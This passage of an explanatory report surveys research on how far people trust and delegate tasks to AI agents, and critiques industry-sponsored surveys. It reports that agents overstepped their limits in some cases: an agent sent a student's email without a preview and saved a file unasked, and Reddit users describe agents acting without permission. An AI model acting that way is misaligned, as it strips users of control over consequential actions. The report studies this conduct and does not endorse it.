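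Yet the students kept control in 79.3% of the trials in which they rated their trust at 3 or 4. Of the 153 trials with a rating of 3, only 18 ended in full delegation, and in 26 the student refused the AI's help altogether. At the top rating of 4, students delegated fully in 27 trials and chose to check in 37, so a company that treated that rating as permission to act unsupervised would have been wrong more often than right. Low ratings were a much safer guide, since students who rated their trust at 2 or below delegated fully in only three of 175 trials.

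One explanation is that the rating measured how good the answers looked. Mayer and colleagues define trust as accepting vulnerability, and a person who insists on checking has not yet accepted much of it, however high the rating. Whether people check also depends on things a rating doesn't measure, such as how bad a mistake would be and how long checking takes. A parent might rate a booking agent 4 out of 4 and still read the dates before paying, because reading them takes ten seconds and a wrong date could cost $2,000.

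The 58.7% probably overstates how often people would check, because the students were stating an intention about a future video and nothing they chose created any work for them. Caution may also fade over time. The odds of a more hands-off choice rose by about a fifth with each successive video, although trust showed no similar rise. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether the students were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired.

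Evidence from real use supports this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. New users let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Some of that increase may have occurred because dissatisfied users quit, leaving the more trusting ones in the data. Programmers can also reverse most changes to code, so coding is a poor guide to whether people would let an agent handle payments.

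### Regret over an email

People may also discover what they object to only after an agent has done it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from a person's own computer. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. The study used invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, three of which appear here.

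| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this in their comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked permission first. They conclude that the regret came from the agent exceeding its authority rather than from errors.

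That is broadly convincing, with two reservations. The email task also had the lowest success score, so weaker work may explain part of the fall in trust. It also isn't clear that the agent exceeded its authority, because the task was to have it write *and send* the email. One student admitted having told it to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students seem to have wanted to give permission a second time, once there was something to read. Similarly, a parent who tells an agent to "book us a week in Spain" may mean it but still expect to see the hotel before the agent books it.

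In the scheduling task, the agent saved the schedule as a file on the computer without being asked to and without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised, although they rated the schedule itself well.

Pochampally and colleagues also suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. The submission check was meant to be the highest-stakes task, yet it was the one where students least wanted to be asked first. But the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it. Students may therefore have been responding to the difference between advice and action, whatever the stakes. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes, and every student did the tasks in the same order.

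People complain about overreach by more than one agent. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from Reddit communities that discuss AI. They found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not want. Those posts described 6,623 separate failures. In 498 of these the agent did work outside the task, and in 276 it took a consequential step without asking. Users complained about needless requests for permission only 81 times. These counts can't show whether overreach bothers people more than ordinary mistakes do, because the researchers excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the job.

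Users' accounts of agent failures can't show how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure. The same users recognised far more failures when they read examples. Of the 16 who read about an agent that flattered its user, 13 had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. People who say how much they would delegate are therefore relying on an incomplete memory of how agents have behaved.

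### What workers want to hand over

Workers who hand a task to an AI agent may be giving up part of their job. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 computer-based tasks that they do themselves. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

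For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of 3, or "moderately". This is a share of tasks, not of workers who want automation. Enthusiasm was mild, with only 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more. The team collected 7,016 ratings, about eight at most for a typical task. Many tasks near the midpoint could therefore have landed on either side of it by chance. Wheeler and colleagues used a very similar question. By the same test, five of their nine areas of life would count as positive, and workplace tasks would just miss.

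Workers who were open to automation mostly wanted to free up time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69.4% of cases. They were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or thought their job depended on, though neither link was strong. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above the midpoint. One participant from that sector said "No content creation" but welcomed help with tedious workflow.

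Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement each task needed, on five levels from an agent working alone to one that needs continuous human input. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Fifty-two AI experts then rated the same tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. The workers' preference was two levels higher on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The experts rated travel agents' work among the easiest to leave entirely to AI.

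The workers' caution may be justified. They know about awkward clients and odd exceptions that an AI researcher reading a one-line task description would miss, though they also have jobs to protect. The experts did not agree closely among themselves either, scoring about 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both groups answered between January and May 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the experts would probably now see less need for human involvement, but it is hard to guess how the workers' wishes have changed.

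### What people ask agents to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined behaviour instead of stated wishes, analysing what 100,000 people asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to do between July and October 2025. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. The most common single tasks included help with exercises, summarising research, editing documents and searching for products. Most of the researchers worked for Perplexity, which has an interest in showing that people find the agent useful.

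Users can still correct or ignore the result of most of these tasks, so the figures are consistent with people giving agents work before giving them the authority to make decisions. But the figures don't prove this, because people edit documents far more often than they book holidays, so travel could be a small share of requests even if everyone were happy to delegate it. The records also don't show whether users watched while the agent worked.

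### Whom these studies speak for

None of these studies used a probability sample of the public. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 61.9% of the 289 respondents had a positive attitude to AI, and more than half used a language model at least daily. The wider public is warier. In a 2025 Pew survey that they cite, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The 15% of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents who would hand over a whole task is therefore not a reliable estimate for all Americans. Usage data is similarly skewed towards early adopters. Yang and colleagues found that the average person in Comet's first group of users made nine times as many requests to the agent as the average person who joined when it opened to everyone.

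Comparisons within the same person should apply better to the wider public. A student who wanted to approve an email but not a file search was equally enthusiastic about AI both times, so enthusiasm can't explain the difference. The ordering of tasks may therefore hold even if the overall level of trust does not. This assumes that other people distinguish between tasks in similar ways, but someone who has never used an agent might worry about the file search too.

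Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to demand confirmation at least as strongly as their students did. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and people who know little about agents may also not know what to worry about. Even unanimity among 20 students leaves room for doubt. If one in seven similar students did not mind an unreviewed email, a random group of 20 would include no such student about 5% of the time.

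A newer problem with online recruitment is that an agent may be answering the questions. In tests from February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that Perplexity's browser agent completed a basic survey in all ten attempts. Wheeler and colleagues recruited partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened out careless respondents with two questions that told people which answer to select, and an agent that follows instructions could pass those. Nothing suggests that this happened on any scale, and running agents still costs too much to make it worthwhile for survey-takers. But if it did happen, it would bias a survey about delegation in particular, because the people most willing to delegate would be the most likely to have an agent fill it in.

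## How far can surveys paid for by companies be believed?

Academic studies of delegation are small, and most of the large surveys about AI agents come from companies that sell agents, protection against them, or advice about them. These commissioned surveys are better evidence of what people hesitate to hand over than of how many people trust or use agents. The headline figure is usually the least reliable. Answers further down in the survey results tend to be more cautious, and they vary much less between sponsors than the headline figures do.

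### More trusted than a best friend

Accenture, a consulting firm, surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries between 7 and 22 January 2026. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) opens with the finding that 74% of consumers would rather rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them.

Figures a few pages later show what people would let the agent do. Again 74%, apparently by coincidence, would tell it to carry out a specific task, such as returning a pair of shoes. Only 32% would let it choose a purchase within a budget and a set of preferences, and they would still check the choice before paying. 9% would let it choose and buy on its own within limits they had set.

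If all these percentages cover the whole sample, at least 42% of respondents preferred the agent to their best friend as a buyer but would not let it choose a purchase, even with a final check. The two answers can be consistent, because most people don't ask their best friend to shop for them either. Someone can rank the agent above the friend and still want neither to buy for them. Preferring the agent therefore doesn't establish trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, which requires a willingness to depend on it.

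Other companies asked more directly and got very different answers. Quad, a marketing company, found that 39% of Americans trust AI agents to make everyday purchases, according to Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada are uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay on its own. That fits Accenture's 9% quite well, though it sounds like the reverse of Accenture's headline.

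Accenture's report does not include the wording of the best-friend question, which could have strongly affected the answers. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an American experiment on this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, but about 57% of a second, randomly chosen group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. If Accenture asked people whether they agreed that they would trust an agent more than their best friend, agreement bias may account for some of the 74%. If it asked them to pick one or the other, people who would trust neither could not say so.

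The report warns brands and retailers that their margins will erode if they wait, and advises them to organise their product data so that agents can find and choose their goods. Accenture sells help with this kind of work. This doesn't make the 74% false, but a headline about the 9% would have given retailers much less reason to act quickly.

### What the methods page leaves out

Wright and colleagues call the sample "representative" without saying what it represents. They don't name the company that supplied the respondents, give the number of respondents in each country, or mention any quotas or weights. Readers therefore can't tell whether every country counts equally in the 74%. The paper defines an AI agent carefully, but doesn't say whether respondents saw the definition. Some of the more striking figures also cover only people who use generative AI at least weekly. For example, 64%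 of this group say that AI helps them feel "seen, heard and understood".

The methods page also mentions "further testing of hypotheses" with a synthetic panel. This usually means that a language model answers questions as if it were various people, such as a retired nurse. Accenture doesn't explain how it built the panel, which hypotheses it tested or whether any published number depends on the result. Simulated answers may help researchers try out a questionnaire, but they are weak evidence about a new behaviour because the model can only extrapolate from what people wrote or did before. Accenture also had an AI system interview 50 real people in five countries, and the report's quotations come from interviews of that kind.

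Undeclared AI respondents are a separate danger for both academic and commissioned surveys. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. So a sponsor that reports only that it removed "low-quality responses" has not shown that the remaining answers came from people.

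### How a score hides the split

Accenture also reduces people's answers to a delegation score between 0 and 1 for each stage of shopping, from discovering products to sorting out problems after the purchase. Each answer earns points:

- 3 if the agent would handle the step completely, with no need for the person to be involved
- 2 if the agent would do the step independently but the person would validate it before the agent acts
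- 1 if the person would work with the agent on the step
- 0 if the person would not involve an agent

The score is the average number of points divided by 3, the maximum. Accenture does not publish the split of answers behind each score, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 9% of people give the first answer, 23% the second, 53% the third and 15% the last. The average is 0.09 × 3 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.53 × 1 + 0.15 × 0, or 1.26 points, so the score is 0.42. A retailer might easily take this to mean that 42% of customers are ready to delegate, when only 9% in this example would delegate fully.

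Very different groups of customers can produce the same score, as these three invented examples show.

| Group | Agent handles it all | Agent acts after approval | Work together | No agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 9% | 23% | 53% | 15% | 0.42 |
| Polarised | 42% | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Cautious | 0% | 26% | 74% | 0% | 0.42 |

A fully automatic checkout would please 42% of the polarised group and nobody in the cautious one. The score doesn't show this difference because its weights give the same value to the step from refusing an agent to working alongside one as to the step from approving its actions to not being involved. Accenture's chart runs only from 0.38 to 0.54, which makes modest differences look large. Even a score of 0.54 could come from a group in which nobody delegates fully, if 62% wanted to approve the agent's actions and 38% wanted to work with it.

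The score is more useful for comparing stages. People were most open to delegating negotiation and the chores that follow a purchase, and least open to delegating payment, which is a plausible order. Accenture also ranked five types of purchase, and recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts came first at every level of delegation. Even for these services, only 12.5% were open to autonomous purchasing. Travel was in the bottom two, although it came top in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, who asked mostly about planning trips rather than paying for them.

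### EY's 16%

EY, another large consulting and accounting firm, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. According to *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 16% said they had used AI that acted on their behalf, without human intervention, in the previous six months. The subtitle contrasts what people do with what they say, but the survey only recorded what people said they did.

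Some of EY's examples are poor measures of trust in AI agents. Ten per cent of people reported that an agent had bought products for them, 11% that AI refilled their shopping carts and made purchases, 11% that it managed their finances or carried out banking tasks, and 9% that they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. A ride in a robotaxi is weak evidence that someone would let software into their email. A regular grocery order or an automatic transfer to savings may involve no AI, and customers can't easily tell. The 9% figure for self-driving vehicles is also surprisingly high, since many of the 23 markets had no robotaxis open to the public. Some drivers probably counted cruise control that keeps a car in its lane.

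These four shares add up to 41%. If the 16% consists entirely of people who said yes to at least one of the four, they said yes to about 2.6 each on average. They may be keen early adopters, or some may be people who tick "yes" to most things, a known problem in opt-in panels. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked members of such panels whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said they did. Careless answers on that scale would barely change a true figure of 50%, but they could account for much of a figure like 9% or 16%.

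The 16% also depends on which countries EY chose, because each market counts equally, as in the Melbourne survey. EY sorted the markets into eight "Pioneers", where 24% had used autonomous AI, and two slower groups, where 13% and 11% had. If the other 15 markets averaged 12%, the overall figure would be (8 × 24 + 15 × 12) ÷ 23, or about 16%. If only four of the 23 markets had been Pioneers, it would have been about 14%. In Canada alone, EY (2026) found 13%. EY picked the Pioneers partly for their high share of autonomous users, so their lead on that measure results partly from how the group was defined, yet EY presents them as a preview of what will happen elsewhere.

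EY describes its method as "a random stratified sampling approach" with quotas on age, gender and location. Stratified random sampling and quota sampling are normally different procedures. In stratified random sampling, researchers divide a complete list of the population into groups and draw people at random from each, which gives a probability sample. With quotas, they accept willing respondents until each group is full. EY does not mention drawing people from such a list. It also cautions that respondents in India, China, Brazil and Japan represent only people with internet access, which suggests that it used an online panel.

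The text and a chart seem to disagree in one place. According to the text, fewer than half of people trust governments or companies to protect personal data used by their AI systems, but in the chart 48% trust governments and 57% trust companies. Perhaps the text means that fewer than half trust both, though few readers would take it that way. A deployer who relied on the text would conclude that most customers distrust companies with their data, which is the opposite of what the chart shows.

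There are also smaller errors. In the press release, EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), the 66% who worry about hacking are "two-thirds", while the 66% who consider human oversight essential are "almost seven in 10". The full report rounds the second figure up to seven in ten. A chart of the markets includes Austria, but the methods note lists Australia instead. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very closely.

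EY's most useful chart gets less attention. It shows whether people preferred AI that acts by itself, AI as an assistant, or no AI in each of ten situations. More people chose the assistant than the autonomous version in all ten. For household shopping online, 19% preferred autonomous AI, 46% an assistant and 36% no AI. None of the three options describes an agent that does the work and then asks for approval, which many people in the academic delegation studies wanted.

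### 68%, 16% or 8%

SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, asked 2,026 American adults how often they use AI agents. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% said they use one at least once a week for a personal task. That is more than four times EY's 16%, although EY's figure should have been higher because it counted anyone who had used autonomous AI even once in six months. A Channel V Media survey of 7,675 American adults in June 2026 found that only 8% currently used agentic AI, according to *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026).

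SEON's finding that 68% use an AI agent every week is hard to believe if "agent" means software that takes actions. In July 2026, Rutgers University found that only 72% of Americans had ever used a major AI tool of any kind. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone who had ever tried AI were now using an agent every week. More likely, many of SEON's respondents were thinking of a chatbot or the assistant on their phone. Bacudo's account of the survey doesn't define "agent".

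A survey in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong shows that a loose definition of an AI agent can produce a figure two to five times as high as a strict one. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned the research company Blackbox to question 1,050 people there in April 2026. Sumsub's *Four in Ten Greater China Consumers Report Negative Experiences* (2026) reports that over 70% use AI agents at least weekly, mostly to ask questions, summarise information or plan. But only 37% of respondents in mainland China, 20% in Taiwan and 15% in Hong Kong had delegated actions to an agent in the first quarter of the year. The same respondents gave both sets of answers, so the gap cannot come from a difference between panels.

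People may also fail to recognise an agent. Sumsub's *Building Trust as AI Agents Take Hold* (2026) reports that when Blackbox showed respondents real examples, only 42% in mainland China and 45% in Hong Kong correctly identified the agent. Jonathan Smetherham of Blackbox suspects that some people mistake ordinary assistants for agents, while others use agents without realising it. The second mistake would make surveys undercount agent users, so the true figure may not be close to the lowest estimate.

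Differences in samples probably explain part of the gap between SEON and EY. SEON surveyed one country online, while EY averaged results from 23 countries, some of which have taken up AI slowly. SEON weighted its data to the US population on nine demographic variables. It weighted a World Cup survey in the same way and reported a "credibility interval", a model-based range that pollsters typically use when they have not drawn people at random, so the agent survey probably came from a similar panel. SEON's results also appeared about seven months after EY's, by which time more people will have tried agents. Growth in use cannot explain the difference from Channel V Media's 8% in June, though.

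Channel V Media's headline figure also needs care. The company reports that 40% of Americans would let an agent take on at least one everyday task, but only 12% chose the most popular task, booking a restaurant. The share of people who tick at least one box grows as the list gets longer. If eight tasks each appealed to a different 5% of people, the headline figure would be 40% even though 95% had rejected each task. Rijo points out that Channel V Media did not disclose the number of tasks or how it defined an agent. The company sells help with how AI systems describe brands, so it benefits if clients believe that agents will soon choose what people buy.

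### Findings that fit the product

A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had funded them. Studies with manufacturer funding reached conclusions favourable to the product about a third more often than other studies, although they scored no worse on most standard checks for bias. This suggests that much of the influence came from choices those checks don't cover, such as what to compare the product with and which results to publish. That figure doesn't apply to surveys, but a company that surveys customers makes similar choices and can decide not to publish an unwelcome result.

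Companies that sell security tend to report fear of AI, while companies that sell marketing tools tend to report enthusiasm. Thales, which sells software for controlling access to systems, reports in its *2026 Digital Trust Index* (2026) that 77% of people are uneasy about AI acting on their behalf. Adobe's *The agentic AI acceptance curve* (2026) reports that three in five consumers would be more loyal to a brand with proactive AI that anticipates their needs. Both may be accurate answers to the questions asked. But sponsors' interests can favor either kind of result, so a reader can't correct for them simply by discounting the optimistic ones.

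Sumsub is the clearest case of a company whose survey findings fit its product. In January 2026 it launched a tool that ties an AI agent to a verified person (Tarre, 2026, *Sumsub unveils AI tool tying agents to human users*). Its survey in April found that 74% of people in Hong Kong and 82% in mainland China would be more comfortable with an agent that carried a "verified" label, but few people would object to a free extra safeguard. When the survey asked what would increase their comfort, only 38% cited additional verification checks, about the same as platform protections (39%) and stronger regulation (37%). Extra checks are not quite the same as a label, but demand for verification looks much more ordinary when compared with demand for other measures.

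Sumsub also reports that 44% of respondents had experienced at least one bad outcome linked to AI agents, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase. In each of the three places, a smaller share had recently delegated any action to an agent. Some harms, such as leaks, don't require delegation, and some incidents may be older. Even so, people who can't pick out an agent from a set of examples can't reliably tell whether an agent caused a fraud.

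Sponsors and pollsters can also interpret the same number differently. Sumsub's press release says 77% would *feel more secure* if agents needed human approval. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* says 77% *prefer* human approval before an agent acts. Someone might feel safer with an approval step but still not want one because it is tedious. The two also emphasize different results. Sumsub's list of key findings begins with the 59% of self-described early adopters who trust agents to work without human review. Blackbox reports that only one in ten respondents overall are fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions. Blackbox has something to sell too, and its article ends by inviting companies to hire it for research on agents.

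Okta, which sells login and identity software, favours findings about permission. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, reports that 37% of North Americans surveyed would either let AI make final decisions and act for them, or let it handle routine jobs and minor choices. For most uses, willingness rises above 50% if people can approve or undo an action. The 37% combines two different answers. The *Customer Identity Trends Report* from Auth0, Okta's login business, found that only 6% of consumers want AI to make the final decisions and act alone. If North Americans resemble the rest of the sample, about 31 of the 37 points come from people who would hand over only minor matters.

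SEON's survey is a partial exception. Bacudo reports that half of respondents said access to human support if something went wrong would increase their trust, and 42% said the same of being able to reverse mistakes. Strong identity verification, the option closest to SEON's business, came third at 39%, and 23% said nothing would help. SEON's chief executive still used the results to recommend the company's "real-time risk signals", but readers can see from the published numbers that more respondents chose human support and the ability to reverse mistakes than identity verification.

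The answer options can matter as much as the sponsor. In SEON's survey, 65% said that the company behind an agent, rather than the customer, the merchant or the bank, should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction. SEON excluded everyone who answered "not sure", so if 30% had chosen that, the figure would be about 46% of all respondents. Blackbox included an option to share responsibility between all parties, which was the most popular answer, at 38%. Only 28% chose the company that built the AI. Some of the difference may come from comparing Chinese and American consumers, and from questions that described slightly different mishaps, but a lawmaker who saw only the 65% might overestimate how far the public agrees.

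### From press release to headline

Journalists often repeat the figures a sponsor chooses to highlight. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026), published in TechRadar, used Accenture's best-friend comparison in its headline. According to the summary under the headline, one in ten consumers "already trust" agents to complete transactions without approval. Accenture's 9% said they *would* let an agent do so, and most of them may never have tried it.

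Some outlets republish press releases without doing any reporting. Metro Atlanta CEO's *Autonomous AI is No Longer Theoretical as Adoption Grows* (2026) is labelled "Staff Report", but it opens with text taken word for word from EY's press release. Anyone who searches for support for the 16% figure will find what looks like a second source.

Articles that report a survey can even reverse its result. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found in early 2026 that 55% of consumers were uncomfortable with AI agents making purchases for them, according to Russell's *Majority of consumers don't trust AI to make purchases for them*. BriefGlance's *AI Shopping Adoption Stalls as Consumer Trust in Autonomous Transactions Plummets* reports that the same 55% were comfortable.

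The original result also differs sharply from Riskified's survey one quarter earlier, in which 70% were at least somewhat comfortable with such purchases (Digital Transactions, 2026). If 55% were now uncomfortable, at most 45% could be comfortable, a drop of at least 25 points in about three months. Opinion rarely changes that fast, so a change in the question, the answer options or the respondents is a likelier explanation. A reader would need details of all three to find out.

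Journalists can report well on the same sort of material. Rijo noticed that Channel V Media's email to journalists put current use of agents at 7%, while its release put it at 8%. The release also said that 66% of baby boomers who use generative AI use it to search. Since only 32% of boomers use generative AI, Rijo calculated that about 21% of all boomers search with it.

### What commissioned surveys are good for

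Companies have surveyed people about agents earlier, in more countries and often in more detail than most academics have. Few university teams could afford to question 25,590 people about buying insurance, groceries and flights. Companies also need some of the answers to be accurate, because a retailer that builds an automatic checkout nobody wants will lose money. Blackbox's *Are AI Agents Rewriting The Consumer Adoption Curve?* warns that usage figures will make the industry look more successful than it is, and recommends tracking what people allow an agent to do.

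The surveys agree fairly well on how many people are comfortable with an agent that acts entirely alone. The share is 6% in Auth0's survey, 9% in Accenture's and about 10% in Blackbox's. Surveys also broadly agree about payments, including one from Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and has nothing to sell in this market. It defined its terms for respondents before asking about banks and insurers. Its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of five possible uses of agentic AI. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Ecommpay, a payments company, surveyed 1,750 people in five European countries and half would not trust an agent with their card details.

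| Source | Sponsor's business | Reluctance to let an agent handle money |
|---|---|---|
| Bacudo, from SEON | Fraud prevention | 50% uncomfortable with it using their card for a purchase they requested |
| Salivio, from Ecommpay | Payments | 50% would not trust it with card details |
| Russell, from Riskified | Fraud prevention | 55% uncomfortable with it making purchases |
| Consumer Reports | Nonprofit consumer testing | 56–74% uncomfortable, depending on the financial use |
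| Forrester | Research and advice | About 75% uncomfortable with it buying and paying autonomously |

The surveys used different questions, and the highest figures come from those about financial services and fully autonomous payment. It is reasonable to conclude that at least half of consumers in these countries are uneasy about an agent spending their money. A more exact figure would be unjustified, because several of these surveys may rely on similar online panels and so share the same errors.

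Who paid for a survey is a separate matter from how well it was done. KPMG, a rival of EY, partly funded the 47-country survey of trust in AI, but the University of Melbourne ran it and published its methods and limitations at length. The Rutgers survey did not use a probability sample, although no company selling agents was behind it. A company-funded survey that used a probability sample and published every question would deserve more confidence than a careless academic poll.

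Disclosure lets readers judge a survey's method and notice a bad sample, though it can't correct one. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey and who conducted it, the exact questions and answer options, the population, how they recruited the sample, the dates, the sample size and the weighting. Accenture gives its dates and total sample size but not its questions or how it recruited people. EY describes its quotas and weighting but not its questions or dates. Consumer Reports' *AES May 2026* (2026), which gives the results of a monthly survey, is a better model. It prints the questions in the order people saw them and notes where the researchers randomised the wording or the answers.

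For a new survey about agents, a reader can get most of the way with seven questions:

1. Who paid, and what would they sell more of if the finding were true?
2. Did respondents see a definition of an "agent", and would a chatbot have counted?
3. Has the sponsor published the exact question and all the answer options, including any for "neither", "not sure" or "only with my approval"?
4. Is the percentage a share of all adults, of AI users, or only of people who gave an opinion?
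5. Does the headline combine several answers, tasks or countries, and what is the figure for each one?
6. How did the researchers find the respondents, and what do they mean by "representative"?
7. How many people would let the agent act or pay without asking? If the headline is about something else, this number is probably much smaller.

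## Does human oversight make people trust AI more?

Human oversight often makes people trust AI more, but usually not by much. Large majorities say that they want people to oversee AI and that oversight would make them trust it more. In experiments that vary oversight, people tend to be somewhat more willing to accept or choose a system that has it, though accuracy, cost and profit often matter more. The effect is largest when people themselves keep the final say over something personal. It can disappear or even reverse when they distrust whoever would oversee the AI.

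### What people say they want

Few people oppose human oversight of AI when surveyed. Seven in ten of EY's respondents called it essential, and the Rutgers researchers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would leave the final decision about a job, a loan or parole to AI alone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 94% of people who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes an error. But few people would want an error left uncorrected, so this figure doesn't show what they would give up to have someone step in.

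Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) ran three studies in the UK and found that people prefer AI to support public-sector decisions rather than make them. This preference could be met by quite different amounts of oversight, from an official who signs off a list to one who reads every file.

The wish for human control has also grown. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about decisions such as granting loans and setting insurance premiums. The average rating of how much human control a loan decision needs rose from 2.55 to 2.81, and ratings rose in almost every other scenario too. The share of answers favouring collaboration between humans and AI fell from 72% to 67%, mostly because fewer people chose an AI decision with human oversight (down from 30% to 26%). If people wanted more human control but less collaboration, some must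 have moved towards leaving AI out altogether. Adding a human approval step may therefore not satisfy everyone who wants more human control.

### What people say would raise their trust

In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with eight endings to the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" The percentages include everyone who at least somewhat agreed.

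| Condition | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of the system using their data | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff to use it safely and responsibly | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
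| An independent third party provides assurance | 74% |

The percentages count the people who expect to trust AI more, not how much more they would trust it. They therefore don't show that human intervention raises trust exactly as much as staff training and slightly less than an opt-out, even though with more than 48,000 respondents a two-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that a right to override the system raised the trust of 84% of people by two points on a seven-point scale, while staff training raised the trust of the same people by a tenth of a point. Both would score 84% in the table, although the right to override had 20 times the effect.

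Respondents could also endorse all eight conditions without considering that a human check might delay a medical result or raise the price of a service. The agreement bias that can inflate commissioned surveys could also have raised every figure here. Seven of the eight figures are within four points of each other, as one would expect if most people were expressing general approval of precautions. Independent assurance is the exception at 74%, but the survey can't show whether people value it less, doubt the assurers or are unsure what the phrase means.

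People may not be able to predict their own trust, either. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, average agreement with these statements rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while willingness to rely on AI fell. Gillespie and colleagues link the rise to growing concern about risks. That seems right, because someone who says "I would trust it more if a human could override it" may mostly be expressing worry. The report's heading for these results, that assurance mechanisms "enhance trust in AI systems", is a stronger claim than the answers support.

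### Hints from studies of agents

An experiment can test whether oversight increases trust without asking people to predict their reactions. Researchers randomly assign some people to see a system with oversight and others to see the same system without it. If the first group trusts the system more, by a wider margin than chance would likely produce, the oversight is probably the reason.

Recent studies of agents come close to measuring how human oversight affects trust, but don't quite do it. In an email task, Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students use an agent that sent the email without showing them the draft, and all 20 commented on the missing preview. This is a little more persuasive than the small sample suggests, because the researchers deliberately recruited students who differed in how much control they preferred. But to measure how a preview affects trust, the study would have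 needed to give half of the students an agent that showed them the draft.

Chiatti and colleagues showed that people who trust AI can still want control over it. Because every student had the option to check in all trials, the study couldn't show whether having control creates trust.

The only evidence from random variation is about systems that recommend or decide, such as software that helps an official with a permit. It may not fully apply to an agent that spends its user's money.

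### Public services

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents had to choose between two systems whose features varied at random. For example, one system for deciding work visas might cost £10 per application, get 99% of decisions right and leave the whole decision to an algorithm, while the other might cost £100, get 80% right and leave only a quarter of the decision to the algorithm. Each person made five such choices about visas and five about residents' parking permits.

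Because the features vary independently, systems with a lot of human involvement are on average no cheaper, more accurate or more open than systems without it, so researchers can compare how often people choose each kind. For example, using invented figures, if people chose systems with 75% human involvement 54% of the time and fully automated ones 48% of the time, the effect of human involvement, known as the average marginal component effect, would be six percentage points. Unlike the Melbourne question, this method doesn't let people favour everything, because choosing the system with more human involvement often means rejecting a cheaper or more accurate one.

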